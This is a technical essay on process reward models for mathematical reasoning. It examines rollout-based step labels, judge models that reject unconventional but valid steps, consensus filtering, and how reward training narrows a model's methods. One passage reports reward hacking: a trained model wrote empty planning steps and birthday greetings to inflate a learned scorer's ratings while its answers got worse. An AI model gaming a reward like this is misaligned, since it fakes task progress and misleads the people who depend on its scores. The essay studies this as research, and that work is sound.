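Twenty problems would be too few, because a simple comparison needs about 140 steps of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false-negative rates of 5% and 15%. Testing those steps with four completers would take about 143,000 rollouts, less than a fifth of the 800,000 in *SAPO*'s example. Finding the problems and checking the solutions would probably take more effort than running the models.

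The experiment should also include false steps. Each solution could have a copy with an error in the step that introduces the method, such as "Each game removes two players". If accepting a step whenever any completer succeeds raises the acceptance rate of the false steps as much as that of the sound ones, the rule has only made the labels more lenient.

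## When do rollouts approve an unsound step?

Checking only final answers lets the elimination argument earn credit, but it also lets a false step pass whenever the completer can still reach the correct answer. In the earlier example, "The first round has 64 games" got a hard label of 1 after three of its eight rollouts reached the correct answer.

### From a false step to the right answer

The completer may correct the error explicitly. A rollout could continue "Wait, 64 players make 32 pairs, so that should be 32 games" and count correctly from there. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) describes a real case in which Gemini 3 Flash received a partial solution with a wrong result for "$7 less than $40". The model labeled the figure a typo, computed $33 and reached the right answer.

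The completer may also ignore the false step. It could leave "64 games" uncorrected, count the eliminated players and answer 63. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) inserted errors into reasoning about grade-school problems. Models of the R1 family gave the right answer without correcting the error in writing in 55–78% of cases, and corrected it openly in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B corrected the error openly in 42.7% of cases and gave the right answer without a visible correction in 20.1%. A model that recovers silently may have fixed the error internally or solved the problem again from the start, and the written reasoning can look the same either way.

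Faulty reasoning can also reach the right answer. After "The first round has 64 games", a completer could leave the error uncorrected and argue that the champion never loses, so one game drops out and 64 − 1 = 63. The face-mask solution with "2 days in a day" also reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

### Flawed reasoning behind right answers

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues measured how often complete solutions with the right answer contain faulty reasoning. They had Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct write eight solutions per problem, drew a random sample of those with the right answer and checked the reasoning by hand. They found errors in 5.1% of the sampled solutions on GSM8K, 11.9% on MATH, 27.4% on OlympiadBench and 43.4% on Omni-MATH.

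These figures come from solutions that started from the problem, not from a chosen step, so they don't measure how often step labels are wrong. But a rollout is a solution that starts partway through. On olympiad-level problems, a right answer from a model like this is therefore weak evidence that the rollout's own steps are sound, and even weaker evidence that the step before them is. *SCAN*'s rule of accepting every step of a solution with a right answer would let at least one error through in more than four out of ten such solutions on Omni-MATH.

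### Labels from rollouts, a judge and people

To compare sources of labels, Zhang and colleagues labelled the same 860,000 examples twice, once using eight rollouts per step and once using a *judge*, a language model that reads a solution and looks for its first error (here Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct). They trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on each set of labels, and two more on the existing Math-Shepherd and PRM800K data.

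| Source of labels | Training examples | F1 on ProcessBench | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Rollouts (new data) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Judge (new data) | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels gave by far the best error detection with the fewest examples. In best-of-8 selection, which ignores the reasoning, the four models scored within 1.6 points of one another, and a majority vote over the eight answers beat them all with 66.2%.

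A narrower test measures how often each model catches a wrong step in a solution that still reaches the right answer. ProcessBench contains 521 such solutions. Averaged over the four problem sets, the model trained on the new rollout labels found the error in 22.2% of them, compared with 26.2% for the model trained on the judge's labels and 38.2% for the one trained on human labels. The model trained on the Math-Shepherd labels found it in only 3.8%.

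Leniency toward flawed steps can't fully explain the low F1 score, though. On Omni-MATH, the model trained on the new rollout labels accepted only 54.4% of error-free solutions, while the one trained on the judge's labels accepted 95.4%. The rollout-trained model was therefore too harsh on sound work as well as too lenient on flawed work. This is consistent with its training labels containing both kinds of error, since completers often fail after sound steps on hard problems. On grade-school problems, where completers are more reliable, it located 62.3% of errors, more than the models trained on the judge's labels (44.0%) or human labels (53.1%).

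### Raising the cutoff

Zhang and colleagues found no improvement when they tried to reduce false approvals by requiring more rollouts to succeed. Using 3 million examples, they raised the cutoff for a good label in increments of 1/8. The F1 score was 40.2 when any success was enough, held steady at a cutoff of 1/8, then fell with every further increase, to 29.5 at 7/8. Best-of-8 accuracy slipped from 65.5% to 64.4%.

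Suppose a good label required at least seven successes in eight rollouts. The false tournament step, with a value of 0.375, would pass less than 1% of the time. But the elimination step, with a value of 0.75, would fail 63% of the time, and a sound step with a value of 0.5 would fail more than 96% of the time. The falling F1 score suggests that many steps with few successes in this collection were sound, so a stricter cutoff did more harm than good. This is probably the best practical argument for the lenient rule, and it favours unusual steps. *GenPRM*'s cutoff did slightly better than hard labels, but it applies to relative progress, so a step doesn't fail merely because the problem is hard.

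Leniency has its own cost in selection. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, analysed a reward model that approves or rejects whole solutions. Let *p* be the share of correct solutions and α the probability that the model approves an incorrect one. If it never rejects a correct solution, the chance that best-of-N selects a correct one approaches

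p / (p + (1 − p)α)

as N grows. With p = 0.3 and α = 0.2, that is 68%, however many solutions there are to choose from. If the model instead never approves an incorrect solution but rejects some correct ones, the chance approaches 100%, because a correct solution eventually gets through. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that reducing false positives should come first.

More samples compensate for random rejections of correct solutions, but they don't help if the reward model rejects every solution that uses a particular method, such as counting eliminated players, and no other method solves the problem. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that the model rejects correct solutions with a probability below 1.

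### Choosing a stronger completer

A stronger completer finishes more sound steps but also repairs more false ones, so choosing a completer involves a trade-off. The values below are invented, and each passing rate is the chance that a step gets a hard label of 1 from eight rollouts.

| Completer | Value after a sound unusual step | Value after a false step | Sound step passes | False step passes |
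|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.05 | 0.01 | 34% | 8% |
| Middling | 0.3 | 0.05 | 94% | 34% |
| Strong | 0.9 | 0.375 | Nearly 100% | 98% |

The medium-strength completer gives the most informative hard labels. With the strong completer, almost everything passes, although the soft labels still distinguish the two steps.

This trade-off could explain why larger completers were no more accurate in the comparison by Xie and colleagues. Their F1 scores make it possible to check. If *t* is the share of all steps that are errors with a bad label, and *e* is the share of steps with a wrong label, then

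F1 = 2t / (2t + e)

Accuracy gives *e*, which together with F1 gives *t*. The remaining correct labels belong to sound steps. This calculation treats errors as the positive class for F1, because only that reading fits the relabelling results below. It produces the last two columns, which are percentages of all steps.

| Completer | Accuracy | F1 | Errors with a bad label | Sound steps with a good label |
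|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math 1.5B | 65.5% | 0.698 | 40% | 26% |
| Math 7B | 64.6% | 0.674 | 37% | 28% |
| Math 7B Instruct | 66.5% | 0.671 | 34% | 32% |
| Math 1.5B Instruct | 66.5% | 0.650 | 31% | 35% |
| General 14B Instruct | 61.0% | 0.551 | 24% | 37% |
| General 32B Instruct | 63.1% | 0.549 | 22% | 41% |
| General 7B Instruct | 61.0% | 0.521 | 21% | 40% |

Completers that accept more sound steps almost always catch fewer errors. The general models with 7 and 32 billion parameters get nearly identical results, so size doesn't explain the order. The mathematics models and the general models differ more. Within this family, switching completers looks more like moving a cutoff for accepting steps than improving the labels.

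Models trained to reason at length may approve unsound steps even more often. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that on some tasks they recovered from failures at two to three times the rate of ordinary instruction-following models, though on one logic test the ordinary models recovered more often. When neither type showed a failure, both were right 96–99% of the time, so the ability to recover accounted for much of the difference between them. The same ability that helps a model solve problems makes it worse at exposing errors when it is used as a completer. Ding and colleagues similarly found that their more capable Qwen completer placed errors too late mostly on questions it could answer reliably.

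### Discounting rollouts that correct the step

Xie and colleagues try to avoid counting rollouts that repair the step under test as successes. A judge checks each rollout that reaches the right answer, and if a later step explicitly revises or contradicts the step under test, the rollout counts as a failure for that step. The program then computes the hard label as usual. In the tournament example, a rollout containing "Wait, that should be 32 games" would no longer support the false step.

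With the general 7-billion-parameter model as completer and a judge of the same size, relabelling raised the F1 score of the labels from 0.521 to 0.685 and their accuracy from 61.0% to 68.2%. Relabelling improved the labels from all seven completers. A reward model trained on relabelled data scored 44.3 on ProcessBench, compared with 30.4 for one trained on the original labels. In one example, a solution factors 10,101 into 3 × 7 × 481 and treats 481 as prime, although it equals 13 × 37. The reward model trained on the original labels gave that step 88.9 out of 100, and the one trained on relabelled data gave it 42.6.

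Relabelling also marks some sound steps as bad, which these scores obscure. It can only change good labels to bad ones. By the same calculation as before, errors labelled bad rose from 21% to 35% of all steps, while sound steps labelled good fell from 40% to 34%. The method wrongly relabelled about one sound step for every two errors it newly caught.

Unusual steps may be especially prone to this mistake. After "Each game removes one player", a completer might write "Let me count the rounds instead" and reach 63. This changes the method without correcting anything, but a small judge could mistake it for a correction. The earlier completer follows the idea half the time and succeeds with it only 20% of the time, but still gives the step a value of 0.55. If the judge discounted every rollout that changed methods, only 10% of rollouts would still count as successes, and the chance of a good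 label would fall from almost 100% to 57%. Xie and colleagues did not sort their steps by method, so how often this happens is unknown.

A judge that looks for explicit corrections would miss silent recoveries. The R1 models rarely corrected inserted errors openly, so with a completer like them, the judge would leave most of the false approvals in place.

Jia and colleagues don't use a completer. Their reward model predicts, for each prefix, the probability that it contains an error. They combine these probabilities into one prediction for the whole solution, using a weighted average that favours the highest ones, and train the model to make that prediction match whether the final answer was wrong. On the Math-Shepherd solutions, this gave an F1 score of 40.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 27.8 for hard rollout labels.

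Under this scheme, no completer can repair a flawed step, but the model still learns to accept the steps of a flawed solution that reaches the right answer. The scheme may also misjudge unusual methods. Jia and colleagues note that it can misjudge correct prefixes in wrong solutions, and if models usually fail when they try the elimination argument, its opening step will appear mostly in such solutions.

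### Adding a judge's verdict on the step itself

In *consensus filtering*, a judge examines the original solution instead of the rollouts. Zhang and colleagues keep a solution only if the judge and the hard labels from rollouts agree on where the first error is. This kept about 40% of the 860,000 examples. The resulting reward model scored 46.3 on ProcessBench, well above the 40.1 for rollout labels and about the same as the 46.5 for the judge's labels on the full set.

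Filtering kept half of the 3 million examples and raised the F1 score for hard labels from 40.2 to 66.5. The score for soft labels rose only to 49.3, although both kinds of label had scored the same before filtering. These are large gains, but it is hard to tell how much the rollouts contributed because there is no comparable result for the judge's labels alone at that scale.

A false step that the completer repairs will usually drop out of the data if the judge recognizes the error. A sound unusual step drops out if the judge rejects it and the rollouts don't. If both reject it, the step stays in the data as an error. Let *r* be the probability that rollouts reject a certain kind of sound step and *j* the probability that the judge does. If their mistakes are independent, the share of the surviving steps of this kind that have a bad label is

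rj / (rj + (1 − r)(1 − j))

Without the filter, the share of mislabeled steps is *r*. Filtering lowers this share when *j* is below one half and raises it when *j* is above one half. With *r* = 0.1 and *j* = 0.05, the filter keeps 86% of the steps, and 0.6% of those are mislabeled. With *r* = 0.1 and *j* = 0.8, it keeps only 26%, and 31% of those are mislabeled. Whether consensus filtering helps unusual steps therefore depends on the judge's accuracy on those steps, not on its average accuracy.

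Zhang and colleagues did not tell their judge to prefer familiar methods. They gave it no reference solution and asked it whether each paragraph was logically and mathematically valid. The same judge accepted 91–97% of the error-free solutions in ProcessBench, but most of those solutions probably use familiar methods.

Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026), in *Beyond the Answer Key*, tested judges on valid but unconventional steps. They used linear equations such as 4x + 7 = 2x − 5, where a program can check every step exactly. The standard solution subtracts 2x from both sides. An unconventional one first doubles both sides to get 8x + 14 = 4x − 10, then continues correctly to x = −6. Other variants include adding a term to both sides, or squaring both sides and checking the resulting candidates.

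| Judge | Valid standard solutions rejected | Valid unconventional solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 1.7% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.1% | 83.9% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 7.8% | 85.3% |

All three rates for unconventional solutions are far above one half. Validity barely affected the judges' verdicts on these solutions. GPT-OSS rejected about 72% of the flawed ones, a slightly lower rate than for the valid ones. Mazdarani and Toxtli call this *template sensitivity*, since the models seem to treat the first unfamiliar move as an error.

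Two of the six kinds of variation, squaring and multiplying by an expression in x, can introduce false roots. They alone can't account for the overall rejection rate of 75.6%. A judge that rejected every solution of those two kinds would still have to reject at least 63% of the others to reach that rate.

The evidence is still narrow. The equations are simple, the three judges are small open models, and many of the variations are harmless detours rather than improvements like the elimination argument. A capable judge might reject pointless doubling and still accept a shortcut. But a judge that can't recognize doubling both sides as valid is a poor safeguard for stranger steps. Asking it repeatedly doesn't help much, and for GPT-OSS, a majority vote over seven responses lowered the acceptance rate for valid unconventional solutions from 24.4% to 18.6%.

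Training can change this. Mazdarani and Toxtli fine-tuned the models on labelled solutions with explanations refined by Gemini 3 Flash. Phi-4-Reasoning then accepted 93.6% of the valid unconventional solutions and rejected at least 96.9% of the flawed ones. Qwen3-14B accepted 85.6% of the valid ones but rejected fewer than a third of the flawed ones, so it mostly became more lenient. The tests used the same kinds of variation as the training data, so it is unclear whether even Phi-4-Reasoning learned to check validity in general or only for those kinds of variation.

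Another bias besides familiarity is probably involved. Zhang and colleagues used Qwen models to write, complete and judge the solutions, and model judges tend to favour their own output. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that this preference persisted on a coding test even among the texts most predictable to each judge, so predictability does not fully explain it.

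Judges can also be too lenient. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), the main failure was grading proofs too high. The human grader gave one proof a 5, while the model gave it a 7 in all sixteen attempts. In one attempt the model noticed the mistake, an index off by one, but dismissed it as a typo. If the completer overlooks a mistake as readily as the judge does, consensus filtering keeps the false step and labels it as good.

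*LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three language-model judges with human experts on logic problems that have several valid proofs. The judges agreed with the experts on 77–87% of steps. One judge rejected a valid step that combined several inferences, concluding that C is false because either A or B holds and each rules out C. In another case, judges accepted a step that omitted the rule it needed, apparently because the conclusion was plausible. When a language model instead translated each step into formal logic and a theorem prover checked it, agreement with the experts rose to as much as 98.8%. The prover's result doesn't depend on whether the reasoning is familiar, but the translation can still be wrong, and the method works only for reasoning that can be expressed in formal logic.

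## Does a model trained on rollout labels stay tolerant of unusual steps?

Better labels solve only part of the problem, because a process reward model has to score steps that have no labels. A rollout label for "Each game removes one player" comes from running a completer on that step. The reward model runs no rollouts and scores the step using what it learned from other steps, so the score can be low even if every training label was right.

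### How correct labels can lead to a low score

Process reward models usually learn by minimizing cross-entropy, a measure of how far their scores are from the labels. If a model can't tell certain steps apart, the score that minimizes cross-entropy is the average of their labels.

Suppose 1,000 steps in the training data look unfamiliar to the model. Of these, 100 are sound shortcuts, all labeled 1, and 900 are confused attempts, 180 of which are also labeled 1. If the model can't tell the two kinds apart, the best score it can give them all is (100 + 180) / 1,000 = 0.28. With a cutoff of 0.5, it would reject every shortcut, even though all of them were labeled 1.

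The example assumes that unfamiliar steps are wrong more often than familiar ones. This seems likely for solutions written by language models, which presumably make more mistakes when they use unfamiliar methods.

Unfamiliarity can also raise a step's score. Agrawal and colleagues point out that even failed solutions often contain many correct steps before the first decisive error, so correct steps can outnumber incorrect ones. If 80% of all labels are 1 and a model has learned nothing specific about some kind of step, its best prediction is 0.8, and the step passes. Agrawal and colleagues partly blame this imbalance for the high scores that reward models give to plausible but wrong steps. "The first round has 64 games" would benefit from both the imbalance and its resemblance to a good step. Whether a sound step scores too low therefore depends on which other steps the model groups it with,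 and not just on how rare it is.

### False alarms on error-free solutions

Nobody appears to have tested process reward models on a set of sound but unusual steps, as Mazdarani and Toxtli did for judges. The closest available measure is the false-alarm rate, the share of error-free ProcessBench solutions in which a model reports an error. Xie and colleagues published the results needed to calculate it.

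| Model | Step labels used in training | False alarms, GSM8K | False alarms, Omni-MATH | Errors located, Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline by Xie and colleagues | Rollouts | 7.3% | 45.4% | 12.9% |
| Math-Shepherd | Rollouts | 8.3% | 27.0% | 14.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Rollouts filtered by a judge | 3.6% | 17.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as judge | None | 3.1% | 9.1% | 36.6% |

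The baseline was trained on hard labels for 128,000 solutions, with eight rollouts per step. It reports an error in almost half of the sound olympiad-level solutions but finds the actual error in only about an eighth of the flawed ones, so strictness alone can't explain its false alarms. The consensus-filtered model raises far fewer false alarms and locates four times as many errors. However, it had more than ten times as many training examples, so the filter may not account for all of the improvement.

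Several things besides intolerance of unusual reasoning affect the 45.4% figure. One is the difficulty of the problems. GPT-4o, which served as a judge and was not trained on rollout labels, raised false alarms in 8.8% of the GSM8K solutions and 34.4% of the Omni-MATH ones. Another is the length of the solutions, because one low step score is enough to flag a solution. If a model wrongly flagged 5% of sound steps independently of one another, it would raise a false alarm in 19% of four-step solutions and 46% of twelve-step ones. Every rate in the table also depends on the cutoff. Finally, the baseline may have learned the false negatives in its labels, which are common on hard problems.

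A low rate doesn't prove tolerance either. If 5% of the error-free GSM8K solutions used an unusual method and the baseline rejected all of them, those rejections would make up 5 percentage points of its 7.3% rate.

Xie and colleagues first corrected the labels by discounting rollouts that repair the step under test, which had little effect on these rates. On Omni-MATH, the false-alarm rate fell only from 45.4% to 44.3%. Letting the reward model revise its own labels then lowered it to 38.1%. This second correction helped sound solutions somewhat more on Omni-MATH than on MATH.

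The matched solutions proposed earlier for testing completers would also give a cleaner test of reward models, as long as both solutions to a problem had the same number of steps. This test would need no rollouts.

### Which parts of a step affect its score?

Without such a test, the next best evidence comes from experiments on what reward models respond to. In *What Are Step-Level Reward Models Rewarding?*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2024) separated the words in a step from its equations by having Llama-3-8B-Instruct describe each step in words before doing the calculation. They estimated the value of each step with Monte Carlo tree search and used pairs of steps whose values differed by more than 0.7 as training data. They trained four reward models on different parts of the text, then used each one to choose the best of five candidates from Llama at every step.

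| What the reward model reads | GSM8K accuracy | MATH accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No reward model | 78.5% | 31.2% |
| All words and equations | 86.2% | 38.6% |
| All equations, no words | 85.8% | 39.6% |
| Latest equation only | 82.1% | 37.5% |
| Everything so far, plus the next step in words only | 79.4% | 31.0% |

With reward models built on DeepSeek-Math-7B, removing the words made no significant difference, and the model that scored a plan from its description barely helped. With Qwen2-7B, the plan-scoring model gained 3.3 points on GSM8K, about as much as the model that was given only the latest equation, but it still gained almost nothing on MATH.

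This could lead a reward model to undervalue the elimination argument, which is justified in words. Its only equation is 64 − 1 = 63, and a model that relies on equations has little basis for judging whether subtracting 1 makes sense. But the plan-judging model also had a harder task than the others, because it had to score a step before seeing the calculation and so couldn't catch arithmetic errors. Its poor results don't prove that reward models ignore a good verbal argument.

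The cutoff of 0.7 for the gap between two steps' values gives unusual steps some protection. If the usual step has a value of 0.9 and the unusual one 0.5, the gap is too small for the pair to enter the training data, so the reward model doesn't learn from it to prefer the usual step. But if the completer almost always fails after the unusual step, the pair would still enter the data.

Two other results are mildly encouraging. Ma, Chen and colleagues found that their reward models tended to score shorter solutions higher, although length was not part of the training signal. This would help a shortcut like the elimination argument. An equations-only reward model trained on the small Llama's steps also raised the 70-billion-parameter Llama's accuracy from 90.4% to 93.0% on GSM8K and from 48.5% to 54.1% on MATH. Its scoring was thus useful on a stronger model's steps, though the two Llamas may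 well solve problems in similar ways.

### A preference for similar patterns

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, looked for a different kind of preference. They trained one reward model on mathematics and another on programming, and used each in its own field to select among responses by Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. To compare two responses, they fed each to a reference model and recorded how much each weight contributed to the output, measured as the absolute value of the weight times its gradient. Two responses get a high similarity score when the same weights contribute to both in similar proportions.

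The average similarity between mathematics and code responses was 26.75 without selection, 29.07 or 29.42 when reward models selected the responses in only one field, and 30.95 when they selected them in both. Chen and colleagues conclude that process reward models give higher scores to responses with similar underlying patterns. In one example, a response that included a pause to rethink got a higher score.

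This is not necessarily a bias against unusual reasoning, because a reward model that works well selects more correct responses, and correct responses may resemble one another more than incorrect ones do. Separating the two explanations would require comparing selected and rejected responses that are all correct, which Chen and colleagues did not do. They also filtered their training data to keep only steps on which several language models agreed about the location of the error, and this could have removed unusual steps before training.

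The mathematics model was also good at choosing correct code solutions. With solutions from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen coder, it raised the success rate on the HumanEval+ programming test from 81.1% to 86.0%, while the model trained on code reached 84.2%. On LiveCodeBench, the rates were 14.2% without selection, 22.6% with the mathematics model and 18.7% with the code model. The mathematics model had learned patterns broad enough to be useful in a field it hadn't trained on.

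Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *The Imitation Game*, got worse results when they used reward models for training. They rewrote programming problems as stories in ordinary language, so that a solver has to track states and apply rules step by step, as a program would. They then trained Qwen3-8B on these problems with GRPO, using four rewards. One depended only on the final answer. Another was the fraction of intermediate results, taken at checkpoints in a correct program, that the solution matched. The other two came from reward models trained on PRM800K and Math-Shepherd.

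| Reward | General reasoning | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 60.2 | 66.7 | 44.6 |
| Final answer | 63.8 | 69.4 | 48.0 |
| Program checkpoints | 65.2 | 70.5 | 47.5 |
| PRM800K model | 61.4 | 67.4 | 45.2 |
| Math-Shepherd model | 62.1 | 65.3 | 46.0 |

Both reward models did worse than checking the answer, and training with the Math-Shepherd model lowered the average in mathematics. Zhang, Liao and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, saying the reward models had learned from conventional mathematical derivations and couldn't reliably score algorithmic reasoning. That is plausible, but they measured the trained model's accuracy, not how the reward models scored sound code-like steps. The trained model might instead have learned to exploit flaws in the scores.

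If overfitting is the right explanation, it isn't specific to rollout labels, because PRM800K has human labels and the reward model trained on it was hardly more useful. The comparison also gives only limited support for tolerance, because the best reward for reasoning came from checkpoints in one program. A solver that used a different algorithm could lose credit for the same reason as under a similarity reward.

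The success of Chen and colleagues' mathematics model, by contrast, may be due to its larger size and filtered labels, or to the difference between selection and training. A reward model used for selection only has to rank a few finished responses, whereas one used for training scores a model that keeps changing until it produces responses that the reward model overrates.

### How training on step values narrows a model's methods

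Training can make an unusual route disappear even if every label is correct. In the earlier example, a model writes the usual step 75% of the time and the unusual step 25% of the time. It succeeds 90% of the time after the usual step and 50% after the unusual one. Suppose training adjusts only the two scores that determine this choice, following the average policy gradient (the direction in which expected reward rises fastest) with a step size of 1. If the success rates stay fixed, the unusual step's share falls to 22% after one update and to 6% after 20.

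If the success rates were equal, the average update would be zero and the share would stay at 25%, apart from chance variation. So the unusual route's share falls only because the model is worse at finishing it. But once that share is small, the model has few chances to get better at finishing it.

In *Distributional Biases in Post-Training*, Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove a more general result for a simplified setting in which reasoning moves through a network of statements, and some moves are common while others are rare. For example, a model can decide whether 3.9 is greater than 3.11 by comparing the digits from left to right or by doing the arithmetic. Both work here, but only the arithmetic works for harder questions, such as whether 0.8 + 3.1 is greater than 2.11 + 1.0. The paper shows that at any statement shared by common and rare routes, the common next move has a larger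 advantage than the rare one. With enough training on final answers, the probability of every rare route falls below any chosen threshold, and the model fails on problems that need one.

The proof by Bu and colleagues relies heavily on the assumption that a valid route's chance of being correct on a given question is proportional to how often the model uses it, so common routes succeed more often by definition. The proof doesn't cover the tournament problem for a solver that can finish both arguments. Bu and colleagues also warn against applying their results directly to large models.

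They also prove that two precautions help to preserve rare routes: leaving out easy questions and penalizing the model for moving away from its starting point. The effect of the penalty is easy to calculate for a choice between two steps. With a penalty of weight β, the best policy gives each step a probability proportional to

(starting probability) × e^(success rate / β)

In the example above, the unusual step would settle at 11% with β = 0.4. But the penalty is often much weaker. *Stop Summation* used a weight of 0.001, at which the unusual step would practically vanish if training continued for long enough.

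### Measurements of lost variety

Most of the measurements come from training that rewards final answers. They are still relevant here because rewarding a model for its own advantages leads, on average, to the same updates.

*All Roads Lead to Rome* (2026) found that the diversity of reasoning in models that handle both images and text dropped sharply in the first 20 steps of GRPO training, when the models had seen very little data. A common explanation, described in *ROAM-GRPO* (2026), is that probability accumulates on whichever successful routes the model discovers first. Rewards for following a required format may add to the problem. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), they can improve accuracy on tests where structure matters but make outputs less diverse.

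Researchers often measure the loss with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts reaches a correct answer, although this does not measure the variety of methods used. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that pass@k falls during training because the model increasingly produces the same few solutions instead of other valid ones.

Cui, Long and colleagues (2026) measured the methods more directly in *The Model Knows Another Way*. They grouped solutions by Qwen2.5 models according to the models' internal activations and found seven candidate strategies, five of which could be reliably brought about by a short written instruction. The models mostly used a single strategy on any one problem. During ordinary training on final answers, they learned to use some of the others unprompted, but other strategies became hard to bring about, even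 with the instruction, before this could happen.

This reduced accuracy. Cui and colleagues tested the model on problems it had originally failed in all 16 attempts. After ordinary GRPO training, it solved 17% of them. With their own method, which tries several strategies during training and rewards the model in a way that keeps them available, it solved 26%. For 73% of these recovered problems, the model's first correct solution used a strategy other than the one it had originally favoured. The model was often able to solve the problems it had failed, but it rarely tried the method that would have worked.

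There is much less evidence on training with a learned step scorer. The progress rewards of Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues raised pass@k, so a learned scorer doesn't necessarily reduce it. But no study appears to have counted how many methods a model uses before and after training on scores learned from rollouts.

*Stop Summation* shows how a model can exploit weaknesses in a scorer, here one trained on PRM800K's human labels. When training used the sum of the step scores, it collapsed within 25 training steps, and the model learned to write high-scoring planning steps without solving the problem. Using the lowest score instead kept training stable for longer. At training step 270, however, the scores rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply, because the model had begun writing messages like "Thank you" and "Happy Birthday". The scorer rated these messages highly because it processes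 text from left to right, so its scores can't account for whether a solution follows.

The scorer mistakenly accepted a birthday greeting as a step, which fits the earlier point that unfamiliar text can score too high as well as too low. Checking the final answers on about a tenth of the problems was enough to keep training stable, and those checks reward any reasoning that reaches the correct answer.

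### Replacing the learned scorer with fresh rollouts

A training procedure can avoid the scorer's errors by running new rollouts from the model as it learns. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) modifies PPO (proximal policy optimization), which normally trains a second network to predict the value of each prefix. *VinePPO* replaces this network with K fresh rollouts per prefix from the current model and uses them to compute advantage labels. Every token in a step gets that step's advantage. The rollouts serve only to estimate values, so the model doesn't learn directly from their text.

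Kazemnejad and colleagues found that the value network ranked alternative next steps barely better than chance, although it had been trained alongside the model it was evaluating. They tested *VinePPO* on models with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters, using GSM8K and MATH. It outperformed ordinary PPO, GRPO and several other methods, and reached their best accuracy in as little as a third of the time, despite the additional sampling.

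Estimates from fresh rollouts also have random errors. With eight rollouts before the step and eight after it, an advantage of −0.3 for the elimination step would have a standard error of about 0.23. These errors average out over many updates because the estimate is unbiased for any K. But if a learned scorer underrates the elimination argument, that error will recur every time the argument appears and won't average out.

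The estimates also change as the model improves. Suppose the elimination step starts with a value of 0.5 and practice raises it to 0.95. New rollouts will show the improvement, while a scorer trained on the old ones may still rate the step poorly. Giving each step its own advantage also helps the model get that practice. When a solution succeeds, the opening step may still get an advantage of −0.3, but the later steps that complete the argument get positive advantages, so the model learns to finish a route even as it becomes less likely to start one.

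It is unclear which of these effects is stronger. Kazemnejad and colleagues measured accuracy, not the variety of methods, and their procedure still favours whatever the current model can finish. It also can't evaluate a step that the model never writes. They sampled 64 solutions per question over all of training. A route that consistently made up 1% of the model's solutions to a question would have a 47% chance of appearing at least once, and one that made up 0.1% would have only a 6% chance.

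Fresh rollouts would therefore work best with a method that makes the model try rare approaches. Cui and colleagues name a strategy in the prompt, while *ROAM-GRPO* shows the model its most common solution and asks for a different one. Nobody seems to have combined either method with step values from fresh rollouts. For the tournament problem, a prompt that rules out counting rounds could produce enough elimination arguments for the model to practice them and for its progress to show in the rollouts.

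## What can be done when final answers cannot be checked automatically?

Labeling steps from rollouts requires a quick way to grade final answers, such as comparing them with 63 in the tournament problem. Suppose the task is instead to explain why a knockout tournament with 64 players always takes 63 games. Every rollout can end with the conclusion given in the question, so comparing conclusions would pass them all. The program would have to grade the explanation itself.

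Most proofs cannot be checked automatically because mathematicians write them in ordinary prose rather than in a formal language that software can check. Legal opinions and poems have no single right version to compare with. Medicine has exam questions with answer keys, but *FaithMed* (2026) notes that a correct final answer gives little guidance on whether the model's intermediate decisions were faithful to the evidence.

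A language model could judge the end of each rollout. If a step has value p, and the judge accepts good endings with probability a and bad ones with probability b, the soft label averages

pa + (1 − p)b

In Mazdarani and Toxtli's tests, GPT-OSS accepted unconventional solutions at rates of a = 0.244 and b ≈ 0.28. At those rates, an unusual step with a value of 0.75 would get an average label of only 0.25 if every rollout continued in the same unusual way. A judge that reads only the conclusion can't penalize unconventional reasoning, but an explanation or a proof has to be graded on its reasoning.

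*FaithMed* skips the rollouts and has a judge score each step against rubrics for tasks such as acquiring, appraising and applying evidence. An unusual step can earn full credit if the rubrics allow it and the judge recognizes its merit. Step scores may still be a weak guide in medicine. *MedPRMBench* (2026) used a trained step scorer to choose among 64 solutions to each medical exam question. The scores helped a little as weights in a majority vote, but didn't reliably rank solutions on their own.

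### Learning a reward from expert solutions

In many of these fields, expert work is easier to find than an automatic test of quality. The obvious way to use it is to reward a model for producing similar work. *Med-R³* (2025), for example, bases part of its reward on the embedding similarity between the model's reasoning and a reference. This reward has the same drawbacks for unusual reasoning as other similarity rewards.

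*Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from the same expert work but tries to infer the reward that the expert's behaviour would maximize. The model then trains on that reward. Researchers hope the reward will also apply to good solutions that no expert wrote.

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, train a second model, the *critic*, to separate good reasoning from bad, and use its scores as rewards. They reject the simplest training set, which labels all expert text good and all model text bad, because it encourages the critic to recognize style instead of quality. For example, an elimination argument would be labeled bad just because the model wrote it.

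The method, Reasoning Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (R-AIRL), changes both sets. The good set contains the expert solutions and any model solution whose final answer matches the expert's. The bad set contains the other model solutions and corrupted copies of the expert solutions. For arithmetic, a program makes the corrupted copies by flipping signs, changing numbers slightly or swapping the final answer with an earlier number. For medical and general academic questions, ChatGPT writes plausible reasoning that leads to a wrong option.

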